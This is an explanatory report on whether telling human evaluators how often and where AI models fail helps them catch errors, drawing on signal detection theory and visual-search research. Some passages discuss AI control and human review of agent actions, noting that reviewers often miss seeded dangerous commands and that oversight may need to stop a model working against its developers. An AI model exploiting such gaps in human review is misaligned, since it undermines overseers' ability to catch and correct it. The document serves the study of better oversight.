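# Does telling human evaluators the base rates of model failures improve error detection?

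## What evaluators can be told and how detection is measured

People who rate, test or approve the output of AI models miss some of the models' errors. One easy and possible remedy is to brief them first on how often the model fails, in what ways, on which inputs and with what consequences. Psychology researchers have long asked much the same question about airport screeners and radiologists. Few experiments have varied what people know in advance about the AI output they judge, so most of the evidence comes from related tasks (visual search, radiology, code review, working with AI advice), and each result must be applied to AI evaluation with some care.

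### Who judges AI output, and why people still do it

An evaluator is a person who judges AI output, in one of roughly three roles. One is the rater, who scores outputs. In *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs* (Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues, 2025), a language model wrote clinical notes from transcripts of doctors' consultations, and 50 doctors checked them. Two doctors compared each sentence of a note with the transcript and labelled it a hallucination, meaning something the model made up, if they found no support for it. They also looked for relevant facts in the transcript that the note had left out. A senior clinician settled disagreements.

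A red-teamer tries to provoke failures. Rojas (2026) reported in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability* that Google DeepMind opened a three-week public hackathon in November 2026, with $50,000 in prizes for people who could find tasks that the leading models still fail. Entrants have to come up with inputs that make a model fail, rather than sort outputs they are given.

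Reviewers approve or reject outputs, often under time pressure. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, can ask its user for permission before it runs a command. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of these prompts. Most of the commands are presumably harmless. To test whether users would refuse a harmful one, Anthropic paid 1,053 testers to take part in a coding study and replaced one permission prompt in each session with a prompt for a clearly dangerous command. This is a seeded failure, a known failure placed among ordinary outputs to test or train the evaluator. Testers refused the dangerous command 13.6% of the time. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

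Those figures should be discounted somewhat. Anthropic makes the automated check it compared with the testers, and the testers had none of their own code at stake. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Still, this is a large study of the very task in question, and the catch rate is so low that a problem remains even after substantial discounting.

One reason to keep human evaluators is that developers use their comparisons and scores of a model's outputs to train the next version. Random errors tend to average out over thousands of ratings, but if raters reliably pass a certain kind of failure, training rewards the model for producing it. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, opens its *Cognitive Science* agenda with this problem, which it calls "systematic human error". Its researchers list limited attention, idiosyncratic prior beliefs and cognitive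 biases among the causes, and they assume that the model often knows more about the task than the person judging it.

The other reason is control, meaning stopping a model that may be working against its developers. Automated filters do most of the sifting, but AISI expects that a human will eventually need to confirm any costly action based on a filter's output. By default that person will review data that is "nearly all fine", which makes it hard to stay attentive enough to catch the rare failure. AISI asks for research on measuring and reducing the resulting bias. Anthropic concluded that its automated check beats the typical user, but it still recommends that people review the agent's actions themselves for high-stakes changes to production infrastructure.

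The European Data Protection Supervisor, the privacy regulator for the EU's own institutions, warned in a paper on automated decisions that simply adding a person does not ensure better outcomes (EDPS, 2025). It blamed poor implementation and a lack of real control over the system. What the person knows beforehand is one of the few things an organisation can change quickly.

### What a briefing can contain

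The most obvious thing to tell an evaluator is the base rate, or prevalence, which is the share of outputs that contain a failure. In the clinical notes, Asgari and colleagues counted hallucinations in 191 of 12,999 sentences, or 1.47%. The rate depends on the unit counted. Those 191 sentences came from 450 notes, so a doctor who reads whole notes could encounter a hallucination in up to 42% of them, depending on how the errors cluster. The rate also depends on the setup, and 1.47% is an average over 18 setups. When the researchers added a step that first extracted facts from the transcript, hallucinations in a batch of 25 notes rose from 9 to 54. *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a reporting checklist for studies of medical summaries, gives a range of 1.47% to 61.6% across published studies. It is therefore important to distinguish the true base rate from the stated rate, which is whatever number the evaluator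 is told.

A briefing can also give a rate for each type of failure. Of the 191 hallucinations, 43% were fabrications, 30% were wrong negations (such as a note denying something the patient affirmed), 17% muddled the context and 10% misstated a cause. These are shares of failures, but an evaluator judging a sentence needs shares of outputs, which are much smaller. About 0.6% of sentences contained a fabrication and about 0.15% a false causal claim. Most published breakdowns give shares of failures, the less useful form. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026), a test of visual reasoning, sorts 8,573 failed attempts by cause and finds that 53% were failures of perception, 41% of inferring something not directly visible, and 5% of abstract reasoning. Evaluators can use such a breakdown to anticipate what an error will look like, but not to estimate how many errors there are.

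A failure pattern describes the inputs on which a model is often wrong, so an evaluator can use it before reading the output. In the clinical notes, serious hallucinations turned up most often in the treatment plan section. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on questions that people find easy. The best five got 96% to 98% right on a single try, and across the models 73% of the wrong answers involved visual perception. The overall failure rate in that test is a poor guide to everyday use, because the researchers kept only seed questions that at least one model had already failed. Failures were also concentrated in *HumanSightBench* (2026), another visual test, in which eight models each attempted 2,876 items three times. Every model failed every time on 16% of all items and on 62% of counting items.

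Patterns like these may also apply to more than one model. On the tasks in *Humanity's Sixth Sense* that five or more models failed, typically 80% of the failing models failed for the same reason. A team that knows where one model fails therefore probably knows something about where others fail, at least for vision.

The last thing evaluators can be told is magnitude, which is how much harm a failure does if they miss it. Asgari and colleagues called an error major if, left uncorrected, it could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment. By that definition, 44% of hallucinations and 17% of omissions were major, but omissions were so much more common that major omissions outnumbered major hallucinations by 286 to 84. A doctor who knew only that hallucinations were worse on average would watch for the less common kind of major error. Anthropic used a finer scale to grade its agent's actions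 in real sessions, from 0 for an action that the user can fully reverse, through 7 for something like deleting rows from a live database, to 10 for irreversible harm to a whole company.

The magnitude of failures is the information organisations are least likely to have. *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM* cites a review of 30 studies of medical summarisation, only one of which analysed the risk to patients.

### Separating skill from caution

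Evaluators who flag more outputs after a briefing may have become better at spotting failures, or they may just be more willing to flag any output. The number of failures they catch can rise in either case, so that count alone cannot show whether they have become better at spotting them.

Signal detection theory, which psychologists and engineers developed in the 1950s, provides a way to measure error detection. It sorts judgments into four outcomes. A hit is a failure that the evaluator flags, a miss is a failure that the evaluator passes, a false alarm is a sound output that the evaluator flags, and a correct pass is a sound output that the evaluator passes. Landy's handbook chapter *Signal Detection Theory* describes an observer who reduces all the evidence about a case to one number, which here might be how suspicious an output looks. Failures look more suspicious on average, but the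 number is noisy, so the bell curves for sound outputs and failures overlap. The evaluator picks a point on the scale and flags everything above it.

Two quantities describe such an evaluator. Sensitivity (d′, pronounced "d-prime") is the distance between the peaks of the two curves, in standard deviations. At d′ = 0 the evaluator is guessing. The decision threshold, or criterion (c), is the point above which the evaluator flags an error, measured from the midpoint between the peaks. A higher c means fewer flags, so fewer false alarms and more misses.

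Both d′ and c are calculated from the hit rate and the false-alarm rate. Each rate has a z-score, which is the position on a standard bell curve that has that share of the area below it. The z-score of the hit rate minus the z-score of the false-alarm rate gives d′, and c is minus the average of the two z-scores. An evaluator who flags 84% of failures and 16% of sound outputs has z-scores of about 1 and −1, which gives d′ = 2 and c = 0. An evaluator who flags 32% of failures and 0.7% of sound outputs looks far worse at the job but has the same d′ of 2 and differs only in using a stricter threshold.

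Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, proposed applying this framework to how people overseeing AI detect inaccurate and unfair outputs. Studies of AI assistance usually report accuracy and how often people agree with the AI. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) points out that neither measure shows whether the tool's design has shifted the user's threshold.

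In the permission-prompt study, Anthropic reports a hit rate for its testers but no false-alarm rate, so readers cannot compute the testers' d′. Using the 3% of prompts that ordinary users reject as a very rough substitute for the false-alarm rate would put d′ near 0.8 and c near 1.5, which would mean poor discrimination and a strong bias towards approval. But this estimate mixes two groups of people, and some of the users' rejections were surely justified. A deeper problem is that signal detection theory assumes the evaluator looked at the prompt, and a tester who clicks "approve" without reading has no evidence to compare with a threshold.

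The fit is also loose for red-teamers, who have no natural false-alarm rate because they don't review a fixed stream of outputs. It is more sensible to measure how many distinct failures they find for a given amount of effort. The fit is better for raters who give scores, since any cut-off on the scale separates the outputs they flag from those they don't.

### Where the threshold should go

The theory also gives the best place to put the threshold. An evaluator should flag an output when the odds that it is a failure, given the evidence, are higher than the ratio of what is at stake on each side. By Bayes' rule those odds are the odds before looking, p/(1−p), multiplied by how much likelier the evidence is under a failure than under a sound output. For two bell curves of equal width, the logarithm of that second factor at a point x on the scale is just d′ times x. Setting the two sides equal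 and solving for x gives the best threshold, c*:

c* = (1/d′) × [ln((1−p)/p) + ln((value of a correct pass − value of a false alarm)/(value of a hit − value of a miss))]

Here p is the base rate. (Landy measures from the peak of the no-signal curve, which adds d′/2 to the result and changes nothing else.) Prevalence enters only through ln((1−p)/p), which grows as failures get rarer and raises the threshold. Magnitude enters only through the logarithm of the value ratio, which shrinks as misses become more harmful and lowers the threshold. The two effects add, so an increase from one can cancel a decrease from the other.

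Suppose an evaluator with d′ = 2 reviews 1,000 outputs, 50 of which are failures. If she assumes that half the outputs are failures and that both kinds of mistake are equally bad, both logarithms are zero and so is her threshold. She catches 84% of the failures, missing about 8, and raises 151 false alarms. If someone then tells her, correctly, that the failure rate is 5%, and she still considers both mistakes equally bad, she should move her threshold to c = ln(19)/2, or about 1.47. She then catches 32% of the failures, missing 34, and raises 6 false alarms.

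Whether the briefing helped depends on the measure. Her wrong decisions fell from about 159 to about 40, but she let through four times as many failures. Her 40 mistakes were also only about 10 fewer than an evaluator would make by passing all 1,000 outputs unread.

If a miss instead does 19 times as much harm as a false alarm, the value ratio is 1/19, its logarithm exactly cancels the prevalence term, and the best threshold returns to 0. An evaluator who was told the 5% base rate but nothing about the harm would then do more than twice as much damage as one who wrongly believed that half the outputs were bad. The table adds a few intermediate cases, calculated with the same formula.

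| What the evaluator knows or assumes | d′ | c | Failures caught, of 50 | Missed | False alarms, of 950 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half the outputs fail; equal costs | 2 | 0 | 42 | 8 | 151 |
| 5% fail; equal costs | 2 | 1.47 | 16 | 34 | 6 |
| 5% fail; a miss costs 5 times a false alarm | 2 | 0.67 | 32 | 18 | 45 |
| 5% fail; a miss costs 19 times a false alarm | 2 | 0 | 42 | 8 | 151 |
| 20% fail in one group of 200 outputs, 1.25% in the other 800; equal costs | 2 | 0.69 and 2.18 | 26 | 24 | 8 |
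| 5% fail; equal costs; better discrimination | 3 | 0.98 | 35 | 15 | 6 |

The last two rows show how a briefing can help. If the evaluator knows that 40 of the 50 failures are in an identifiable fifth of the outputs, she can be strict there and relaxed elsewhere, and she catches 26 failures instead of 16 with about two extra false alarms. She is no better at telling failures from correct outputs, however, and she now misses nearly all of the 10 failures outside the suspect group. If the briefing does improve that ability, so that d′ rises from 2 to 3, misses fall from 34 to 15 with no extra false alarms. An overall failure rate cannot raise d′ by itself, because it can guide how much evidence she requires before flagging an output but adds no evidence about which outputs are failures.

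Real base rates can be lower than 5%. At the 1.47% that Asgari and colleagues found, the same evaluator should catch only about 14% of hallucinations if she treats misses and false alarms as equally bad. A miss would have to be about 67 times as bad as a false alarm to bring her threshold back to 0. That ratio does not seem unreasonable when a miss leaves an invented line in a treatment plan and a false alarm takes a few seconds of rereading, but it seems far too high for a harmless slip in the patient's history. A single threshold for both makes little sense, which is a practical argument for giving magnitude by failure type.

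Making better decisions and catching more failures are therefore different goals, and a briefing can help with one while hurting the other. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) reaches a similar result with a signal detection model of people deciding whether to take an AI's advice. Leaning towards acceptance improves the final decisions when the AI is more accurate than the person, but can make them worse when the person is more accurate. A reviewer who learns that the model is usually right, and defers to it a little more, may be acting sensibly while missing more of its errors. That could be acceptable to a company that wants few interruptions, but it is wrong for a red team or anyone guarding against a rare catastrophe. The formula will still favour deferring in those cases unless someone includes how harmful a miss would be.

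All this assumes an ideal evaluator who calculates the best threshold from the stated base rate, which people do not do. Landy notes that baggage screeners and radiologists look for rare targets, which justifies a high threshold, but the targets are also dangerous, which calls for a low one. Landy adds that people seem ill-equipped to find the best threshold when the odds are far from even. They miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which researchers call the low-prevalence effect.

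There are three main views of how a briefing affects evaluators. The first is that naming the ways a model fails raises d′, because people then know what to check. The second is that a low stated failure rate raises people's threshold for flagging an error and shortens their search, so they miss more errors than they would with no briefing. The third is that experience outweighs information about either failure types or rates, so after enough outputs evaluators act on the failures they have seen.

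## The case for telling: naming where a model fails

People are bad at guessing where a model is weak, which is the best reason to tell them. *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right* (Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues, 2025) describes how people see a language model write poems and answer intricate questions, so they wrongly assume it won't make mistakes in simple arithmetic. The tasks people find hard are also a poor guide to where a model will fail. *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026) reports a test of six leading models on 85 visual puzzles, such as counting the regions in an image. Three people averaged 96.1%, while the best model scored 10.6%. Claude Fable 5 scored 3.5%, despite doing well on coding and reasoning leaderboards. A reviewer who knew Claude Fable 5 only from its code would probably not have expected such a low score.

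A description of a model's weak spots could therefore give evaluators information they lack and can't easily work out. They can use it to decide which outputs to check slowly. In the earlier example, 40 of 50 failures were in an identifiable fifth of the outputs. The evaluator's d′ stayed at 2 within each group, but her d′ calculated from hits and false alarms over all 1,000 outputs was about 2.45, because an output's group is itself evidence of whether it contains a failure. Evaluators can also use a description to decide what to look for. If a doctor knows that a model sometimes records a symptom as denied when the patient reported it, the doctor can compare every denial in the note with the transcript. That could raise d′ within a group as well.

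Describing a model's failures to users is a stopgap for when developers know about the failures but can't yet fix them. Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023), in *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior*, argue that this is often the case, because the extra training data may be expensive or hard to find and fixing one failure can cause another. Developers had known about some basic failures of language models for years without being able to fix them. Cabrera and colleagues recommend keeping descriptions short and limiting them to common or serious failures, because people start to ignore warnings that appear all the time.

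### Descriptions shown during the task

Cabrera and colleagues tested the idea on 225 workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Each worker did one of three jobs: spotting fake hotel reviews, labelling satellite images or naming birds. For each job, 25 people worked alone, 25 saw an AI's answer to every item, and 25 saw the AI's answers plus descriptions of where it was weak. Everyone labelled 30 items. The researchers later excluded 16 people, most for failing an attention check.

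The researchers scripted the AI's answers to control its errors. It got 19 of 20 ordinary items right, but only 2 of 5 in one weak group and 1 of 5 in another, so seven of its eight errors fell in the weak groups. People in the description condition saw a line such as "the model is 20% accurate for this type of instance" beside each item from a weak group. The researchers told everyone who saw the AI's answers that it was 90% accurate, although it was right on only 73% of the 30 items.

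For hotel reviews, the weak groups were reviews of under 50 words and reviews with more than three exclamation marks. People working alone got 56% right, only slightly better than chance. People with the AI and the descriptions scored about 14 percentage points higher, the only significant difference in overall accuracy between any two conditions. The improvement came from reviews outside the weak groups, where the AI was nearly always right and people followed it. On the weak groups, accuracy did not differ significantly between conditions.

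Cabrera and colleagues suggest that people who knew the AI was probably wrong still didn't know whether to override it. But there were only two possible answers, so someone who read that the AI was 20% accurate on a type of review could have scored 80% on that type by always choosing the opposite of the AI's answer, without reading the reviews. People evidently did not use the descriptions that way.

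The AI was weak on two groups of lookalike satellite images, one of clouds and glaciers and the other of meadows and golf courses. Overall accuracy did not differ between conditions. People working alone got about 90% right, well above the AI's 73%, and those who saw its answers corrected many of its errors without prompting.

In the bird task, the weak groups were two species of wren and two species of woodpecker. People with the AI and the descriptions scored about 8 points higher than people working alone, and they also beat the AI. The woodpecker results are the best evidence in the study that a description can help people catch errors. People who saw only the AI's answers did worse on the woodpeckers than people who had no AI, and the descriptions brought accuracy back up. These participants could tell a red-bellied woodpecker from a red-headed one, but they hadn't trusted themselves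 over the AI until someone warned them.

Most of the gain came from people relying more on the AI where it was right. The descriptions seem to have reduced false alarms (overriding a right answer), but they clearly increased hits (overriding a wrong answer) in only one of the six weak groups. On the ordinary hotel reviews, people who saw the AI's answers scored about 14 points higher than people working alone, and people who also saw descriptions scored about 21 points higher. Cabrera and colleagues think that confining an AI's errors to a few well-defined groups makes the rest of its output look more reliable. That improves accuracy when the rest is reliable, but it could make people less careful about errors that nobody has described.

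Even these gains are uncertain. In all three tasks, overall accuracy did not differ significantly between people who saw only the AI's answers and people who also saw the descriptions, which is the comparison that matters for a briefing. With about 25 people in each condition, the study could easily have missed a moderate effect. People may also have needed practice before the descriptions helped them. In the review and bird tasks, the accuracy of people with descriptions rose significantly over the 30 items, by about 0.6 and 0.3 points per item.

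### Teaching the patterns beforehand

Cabrera's participants never had to recognise a weak group, because the warning appeared beside each item it applied to. A briefing is more demanding, because people have to remember the description and decide whether it fits the output in front of them. Mozannar, Lee and colleagues (2023) came closer to testing this in *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding*. In an earlier study with a simulated AI, some of the same researchers had asked people to work out its weak areas from examples. Only half got them right, and that half performed significantly better. So in the 2023 study, the team identified the weak areas for people.

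The researchers first recorded when people accepted an AI's answers and how well people did without it. An algorithm then searched for clusters of similar items where people relied on the AI too much or too little. A language model described each cluster and revised the description based on the worst mismatches, which were items outside the cluster that fitted the description and items inside it that didn't. For example, one draft described highways at night. After the algorithm found a busy city street as a counterexample, the language model added that the highways had to be uncongested.

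Each lesson started with one example. The learner gave an answer and found out whether she and the AI were right. She then read the description of the cluster, saw how accurate people and the AI were on it, and got advice on whether to use the AI there. She could also browse more examples. At the end she repeated the lessons she had got wrong.

In the first experiment, people looked for traffic lights in blurred photographs taken from cars, with help from an image-recognition model. Each condition had 50 people, who judged 20 images each. Those who had taken the lessons got 82.6% right, compared with 77.2% for those who had not, and the difference was significant after correction for multiple comparisons (p = 0.042). They also took less time per image (5.9 seconds instead of 7.8) and chose the AI's answer more often.

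The evidence that the descriptions themselves caused this improvement is weak. One of the ten includes the phrase "city streets and highways with varying weather conditions, traffic, and signage", which fits almost any photograph taken from a car. Another group, which practised on examples with feedback but got no descriptions, scored 80.4%. The 2.2-point gap between that group and the fully taught one could easily be due to chance, so practice may explain much of the improvement.

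Everyone, even the untaught group, read a card that gave the AI's overall accuracy and its accuracy in several categories, such as 86% on images with no traffic lights and 62% on images with one to four. A careful reader could infer that the AI often missed a light and that its "no" answers were worth checking. The experiment therefore tested what lessons added to the card. People who had the AI and the card scored 77.2%, no better than the 78.5% they scored without the AI's help.

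The second experiment is closer to today's AI evaluation, and in it the lessons did not improve accuracy. People answered multiple-choice exam questions from MMLU, a widely used test of language models, after seeing GPT-3.5's answer and its one-sentence explanation. They got 75.0% right without lessons and 74.4% with them. Mozannar and colleagues suggest two reasons. People alone got only 52.8% right, against 72.9% for the model, so they could do little to correct its mistakes. GPT-3.5's explanations also sometimes included a statement that it could not answer, so people had a warning even without lessons.

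The descriptions were clearer in this experiment than in the first. Most simply named a subject, such as psychology and neuroscience. So people improved only after the lessons with vague descriptions, which casts some doubt on the view that naming the weak spots helps.

### Which patterns are worth teaching

Stringham and colleagues set out to explain why the lessons had failed with a language model. They first asked whether the model's errors formed any patterns worth teaching, and they used two measures to decide. For any group of outputs:

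coverage = wrong outputs in the group ÷ all wrong outputs

error ratio = wrong outputs in the group ÷ correct outputs in the group

Coverage is the share of the model's errors that fall in the group a warning is about. The error ratio shows how often the warning would be justified. An error ratio of r corresponds to a failure rate of r/(1 + r), so a ratio of 1 means half the group's outputs are wrong. The table applies both measures to the 1,000 outputs from the earlier example, with a small group added.

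| Group | Outputs | Wrong | Correct | Coverage | Error ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All outputs | 1,000 | 50 | 950 | 100% | 0.05 |
| The suspect fifth | 200 | 40 | 160 | 80% | 0.25 |
| A small group within that fifth | 12 | 6 | 6 | 12% | 1.00 |

Of the three groups, the suspect fifth is the most useful to know about. A warning about all outputs covers every error but doesn't help people decide where to look. Half the outputs in the small group contain errors, but someone who caught all of those would still have 44 others to find.

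Stringham and colleagues counted a pattern as worth teaching if its error ratio was at least 0.5, meaning the model was wrong at least one time in three. The suspect fifth in the earlier example would fall below that cut-off, even though knowing about it raised the number of failures caught from 16 to 26. The researchers say the cut-off should depend on how the model is used, and that a lower one may suit medicine or a model that rarely fails.

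They found patterns even with the 0.5 cut-off. On MMLU, GPT-3.5 met the cut-off in every mathematics subject and in two health subjects, and those two accounted for 36.7% of its health errors. They also used MathCAMPS, a set of 4,900 school mathematics problems sorted by the skill each one requires. Five skills met the cut-off for GPT-3.5 and covered 37.6% of its errors. For GPT-4o, a stronger model, only one skill met it and covered 11.2% of the errors, which left fewer failure patterns to teach people.

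They next checked whether automatic methods could find these known patterns. A language model graded each method's descriptions from 1 (no match) to 5 (perfect match). The method that Mozannar and colleagues had used never averaged above 3.25, and Stringham and colleagues judged that a description scoring 3 often leaves out something important. Showing GPT-4o all the errors and asking what they had in common usually did better, but still fell short of a perfect match. Poor descriptions may therefore be part of the reason the lessons failed. Stringham and colleagues next tried the same descriptions in a different test. If the descriptions work there, their quality can't be the whole reason the lessons failed.

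### Teaching people to predict failures

Their user study measured whether people could predict when the model would fail, not whether they got the right answer with its help. Twenty people read 20 MMLU questions and said for each whether they would use the AI, would not use it, or were uncertain. They then took lessons based on the descriptions Mozannar and colleagues had generated of the model's strengths and weaknesses, and judged the same 20 questions again. Five of the questions fitted none of the descriptions, to test whether people would apply the lessons too widely.

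Eighteen of the 20 improved. The average improvement was 0.88 standard deviations (p = 0.0009), which counts as a large effect. The 0.88 is Cohen's d, a general measure of effect size, not the d′ of signal detection. The results by subject are more mixed.

| Questions about | Named in a description | Correct before lessons | Correct after lessons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global facts | Yes | 13% | 87% |
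| Sociology | Yes | 33% | 67% |
| Elementary mathematics | Yes | 60% | 92% |
| Logical fallacies | Yes | 36% | 64% |
| Psychology | Yes | 47% | 73% |
| Public relations | Yes | 24% | 47% |
| Marketing | Yes | 50% | 67% |
| Government and politics | Yes | 50% | 63% |
| Business ethics | No | 67% | 83% |
| Computer science | No | 33% | 33% |
| Anatomy | No | 50% | 40% |
| Statistics | No | 50% | 31% |
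| Machine learning | No | 50% | 8% |
| Moral scenarios | No | 64% | 12% |
| Questions that fit no description | No | 0% | 63% |

The first column of percentages supports the claim that people can't guess where a model is weak. Someone picking at random from the three answers would be right a third of the time, but on global facts people were right 13% of the time. Predictions improved in all eight subjects that the descriptions named, some by a lot.

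Results improved on one of the six subjects that the descriptions did not name, stayed the same on one and got worse on four. Stringham and colleagues think people stretched the descriptions to cover these subjects. People predicted failure on 16 moral-scenario questions before the lessons and on only 3 afterwards, probably because they treated these questions as sociology, which the lessons had listed as a strength. People also became less willing to trust the model on statistics and machine learning, apparently because they thought a warning about quantitative calculations applied there.

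A reviewer who applies a warning too broadly makes unnecessary checks, but one who applies a reassurance too broadly misses errors. That is a reason to leave a model's strengths out of a briefing for people whose job is to catch its failures.

The last row of the table casts doubt on the overall result. The correct answer to those five questions was "uncertain", meaning that no description applied. Before the lessons people had no descriptions, so they had little reason to give that answer, and they scored 0%. Going from 0% to 63% on a quarter of the questions would add about 16 points to a person's overall score. The average improvement was 20 points for people without graduate training in computer science and 11 for those with it. If the five questions counted towards the total, most of the measured benefit could have come from learning when to answer "uncertain".

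The design has other weaknesses. Everyone judged the same questions twice, and no control group did so without lessons, so some of the improvement could have come from a second look. The participants were doctoral students in language processing and their friends. Stringham and colleagues first tried online workers, but in a six-person pilot some wrote nonsense and others misunderstood the task. Even after rewriting the instructions, the researchers trusted only two of six people to have understood the task. Paid raters may therefore benefit less from such lessons, although the larger gains among people without computer-science training suggest that expertise isn't essential.

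Participants also saw only the question, not the model's answer. Evaluators normally see the answer, and finding the error in it is a separate skill. The study is evidence that people can learn where to check, but it did not test whether they find more errors once they check there.

### Why better predictions may not improve answers

Stringham and colleagues are still right on their main point, that people's accuracy with the AI's help is the wrong test of whether they have learned where it fails. Someone who correctly distrusts the AI on a question must then answer it herself, and she may not know the answer.

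Suppose the model gets 73 of 100 questions right, and the lessons lead a person to reject 14 more of its answers, of which 10 are wrong and 4 are right. She now correctly predicts whether the model is right on 6 more questions. If she can answer only 30% of such questions without help, she gains 3 correct answers from the 10 and loses about 3 from the other 4, so her score stays about the same even though she understands the model better.

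How much an evaluator gains from being told where a model fails depends on whether she is good at the tasks it gets wrong. *StateSight* (2026), a test of spatial reasoning in models that read images, groups puzzles by whether people's accuracy was at least 80% or below 70%, and by how many of two models solved them. Learning to distrust the model helps most on puzzles that people find easy and models get wrong. Cabrera's study fits this account. People could tell the woodpeckers apart once a description had warned them about the AI, but they could barely tell fake hotel reviews from real ones.

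An evaluator has an advantage over the people in these studies because she can flag an output without knowing the right answer. In the example, a reviewer who flagged those 14 answers would have caught 10 more failures and raised 4 more false alarms. So the null result on MMLU is weaker evidence against briefing evaluators than it looks. This argument holds only if someone else can determine whether the flagged answers are wrong. A rater who must decide alone which of two answers is correct is in much the same position as Mozannar's participants.

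### Whether current models still have patterns to teach

All of this evidence comes from scripted answers and old models. GPT-3.5 failed often enough that warning people about a whole school subject was useful. Current models fail less. The number of teachable skills fell from five with GPT-3.5 to one with GPT-4o, so there may soon be few weaknesses left to name.

*Humanity's First Exam* provides mixed evidence. Kelly and colleagues traced 73% of wrong answers to visual perception, which is very high coverage for a two-word description. But the error ratio may be low. A model that gets 97% right makes about 16 errors on the test's 544 prompts, and about 12 of those would be visual if the 73% figure held. If half the prompts were visual, the error ratio for that half would be about 0.05, a tenth of Stringham's cut-off. A reviewer who knew the pattern would look in the right half of the outputs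 but would find an error in only about one of every 23 she checked.

Narrower patterns can do much better. Four tasks in *An Exam for Active Observers* involved counting, and none of the six models solved more than 3 of the 20 counting puzzles, so each model's error ratio for counting was about 5.7 or more. The warning "Don't trust its counts" is also easy to remember and apply. Newer versions have replaced those models, but the models tested more recently on *HumanSightBench*, which sorts its questions into 21 subcategories, also showed consistent weaknesses on visual tasks that people find easy. Current models still have concentrated weaknesses, at least in vision, but an organisation needs fairly detailed test results to find them.

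Models' inconsistency is another difficulty. The five best models in *Humanity's First Exam* could solve every family of related prompts at least once, but they averaged only 85.8% when they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and close variants. Extra reasoning helped much less with visual prompts than with text. If a model answers the same question correctly on one try and incorrectly on another, a reviewer can't tell from a description of the question whether the answer in front of her is correct.

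Better models may be more consistent. *Free to Look, Free to Reason* (2026) tested two language models on tracing faults to their root causes, with three tries per case. The weaker model solved 32–36% of cases on some tries but not others, compared with 7–8% for the stronger model, so the type of case was a better guide to whether the stronger model would fail. But models may be less consistent under harder conditions. *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (2026) compares the share of tasks that a model solves at least once with the share it solves on every attempt. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the gap was 9 percentage points on a baseline version of the tasks and 27 on a harder version. When a model solves a task only some of the time, a reviewer who knows the failure pattern still has to check the output itself for errors.

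## The case against: a low stated rate makes people miss more

A reviewer who checks an output herself has to decide how long to look and how much evidence to require before she flags it. Both decisions depend on how likely she thinks an error is. If her briefing gives a failure rate of 1 or 2%, she has good reason to expect no error, so she may stop looking sooner or require more evidence, and miss more errors as a result.

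The failures most worth catching are usually rare. In the clinical notes that Asgari and colleagues checked, only about 0.65% of sentences contained a hallucination that could change a patient's diagnosis or treatment. People who know that targets are rare flag less and stop looking sooner, so stating a low rate can make evaluators miss more failures even when the rate is accurate. An overall rate also has little benefit to offset this harm, because it does not help evaluators tell a failure from a sound output. The problem should grow as models improve, because the true failure rate will fall.

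### Missing what rarely appears

In 2005 Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner reported that people searching images missed about 7% of targets when half the images contained one, and about 30% when targets were rare. Psychologists have since found this low-prevalence effect in many other tasks. In Scientific American's *Why We Don't See Lions, Bombs and Breast Cancers*, Wolfe describes a simulated baggage check in which people looked for guns and knives. They missed about 20% of the threats when half the bags contained one, and about 40% of the same threats when 2% of the bags did.

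Laboratory volunteers know that missing a knife has no serious consequences, so Wolfe and his colleagues took the test to a Boston hospital. Over nine months they slipped 50 cases with breast cancer and 50 without into the screening service's normal work, one or two a week. The radiologists missed 30% of these cancers, according to *Even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases*. Six radiologists later read all 100 cases in a session where half the patients had cancer, and they missed a smaller share. People may concentrate harder in a test session than on an ordinary working day, which could explain some of the difference. Still, the hospital radiologists were in much the same position as a reviewer who sees a long stream of correct outputs with a few seeded failures.

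A single failure type can be far rarer than failures in general. Players of a baggage-screening game looked for 78 illegal items, 30 of which appeared less than 0.15% of the time. They spotted these rare items only 27% of the time, compared with 92% for items that appeared more than 1% of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. Some of that gap may exist because a few items were harder to see. But false causal claims were about as rare in the clinical notes as the rare items were in the game, so a doctor could be good at catching common hallucinations and still miss most false causal claims.

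### Two thresholds

Wolfe and Van Wert (2010) explained the effect with two thresholds, the decision threshold of signal detection theory and a quitting threshold, which is how long a person searches before concluding that nothing is there. When targets become rare, people demand more evidence before reporting one and also give up sooner. Ishibashi, Kita and Wolfe (2011), in *The effects of local prevalence and explicit expectations on search termination times*, point out that people can adjust in this way only if they have some knowledge, conscious or not, of the current rate. A briefing is one possible source of that knowledge.

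The two thresholds cause different kinds of misses. A reviewer with a high decision threshold reads an odd sentence in a clinical note but doesn't flag it, while a reviewer with a low quitting threshold stops before reaching it. Telling people to flag anything doubtful would help the first reviewer much more than the second.

Early quitting also distorts the usual measurements. Suppose an evaluator with d′ = 2 and c = 0 starts passing a quarter of the outputs unread. Her hit rate falls from 84% to 63% and her false-alarm rate from 16% to 12%. Those rates give a d′ of about 1.5 and a c of about 0.4, so she appears less skilled and more cautious about flagging, even though her judgment of the outputs she reads has not changed.

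Search time seems to matter a great deal. Peltier and Becker (2017), in *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, had 141 students look for a T among 24 similar shapes. When 10% of the displays contained a T, the time a student spent on displays without one correlated strongly with accuracy (r = 0.79). Accuracy was the hit rate minus the false-alarm rate, so the slower students didn't score higher just by reporting more Ts. The correlation doesn't show that slowing a hasty person down would help, and Peltier and Becker list forced delays among the remedies that other researchers had tried without success.

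A less worrying explanation is that people notice the rare target but press the "nothing there" key out of habit. Fleck and Mitroff (2007) found that the low-prevalence effect disappeared when people could correct their last response. But as Peltier and Becker recount, other researchers who offered the same option still found the effect, and Mitroff later co-wrote a paper that reported it too. An "undo" button is worth having, but it probably won't solve the problem.

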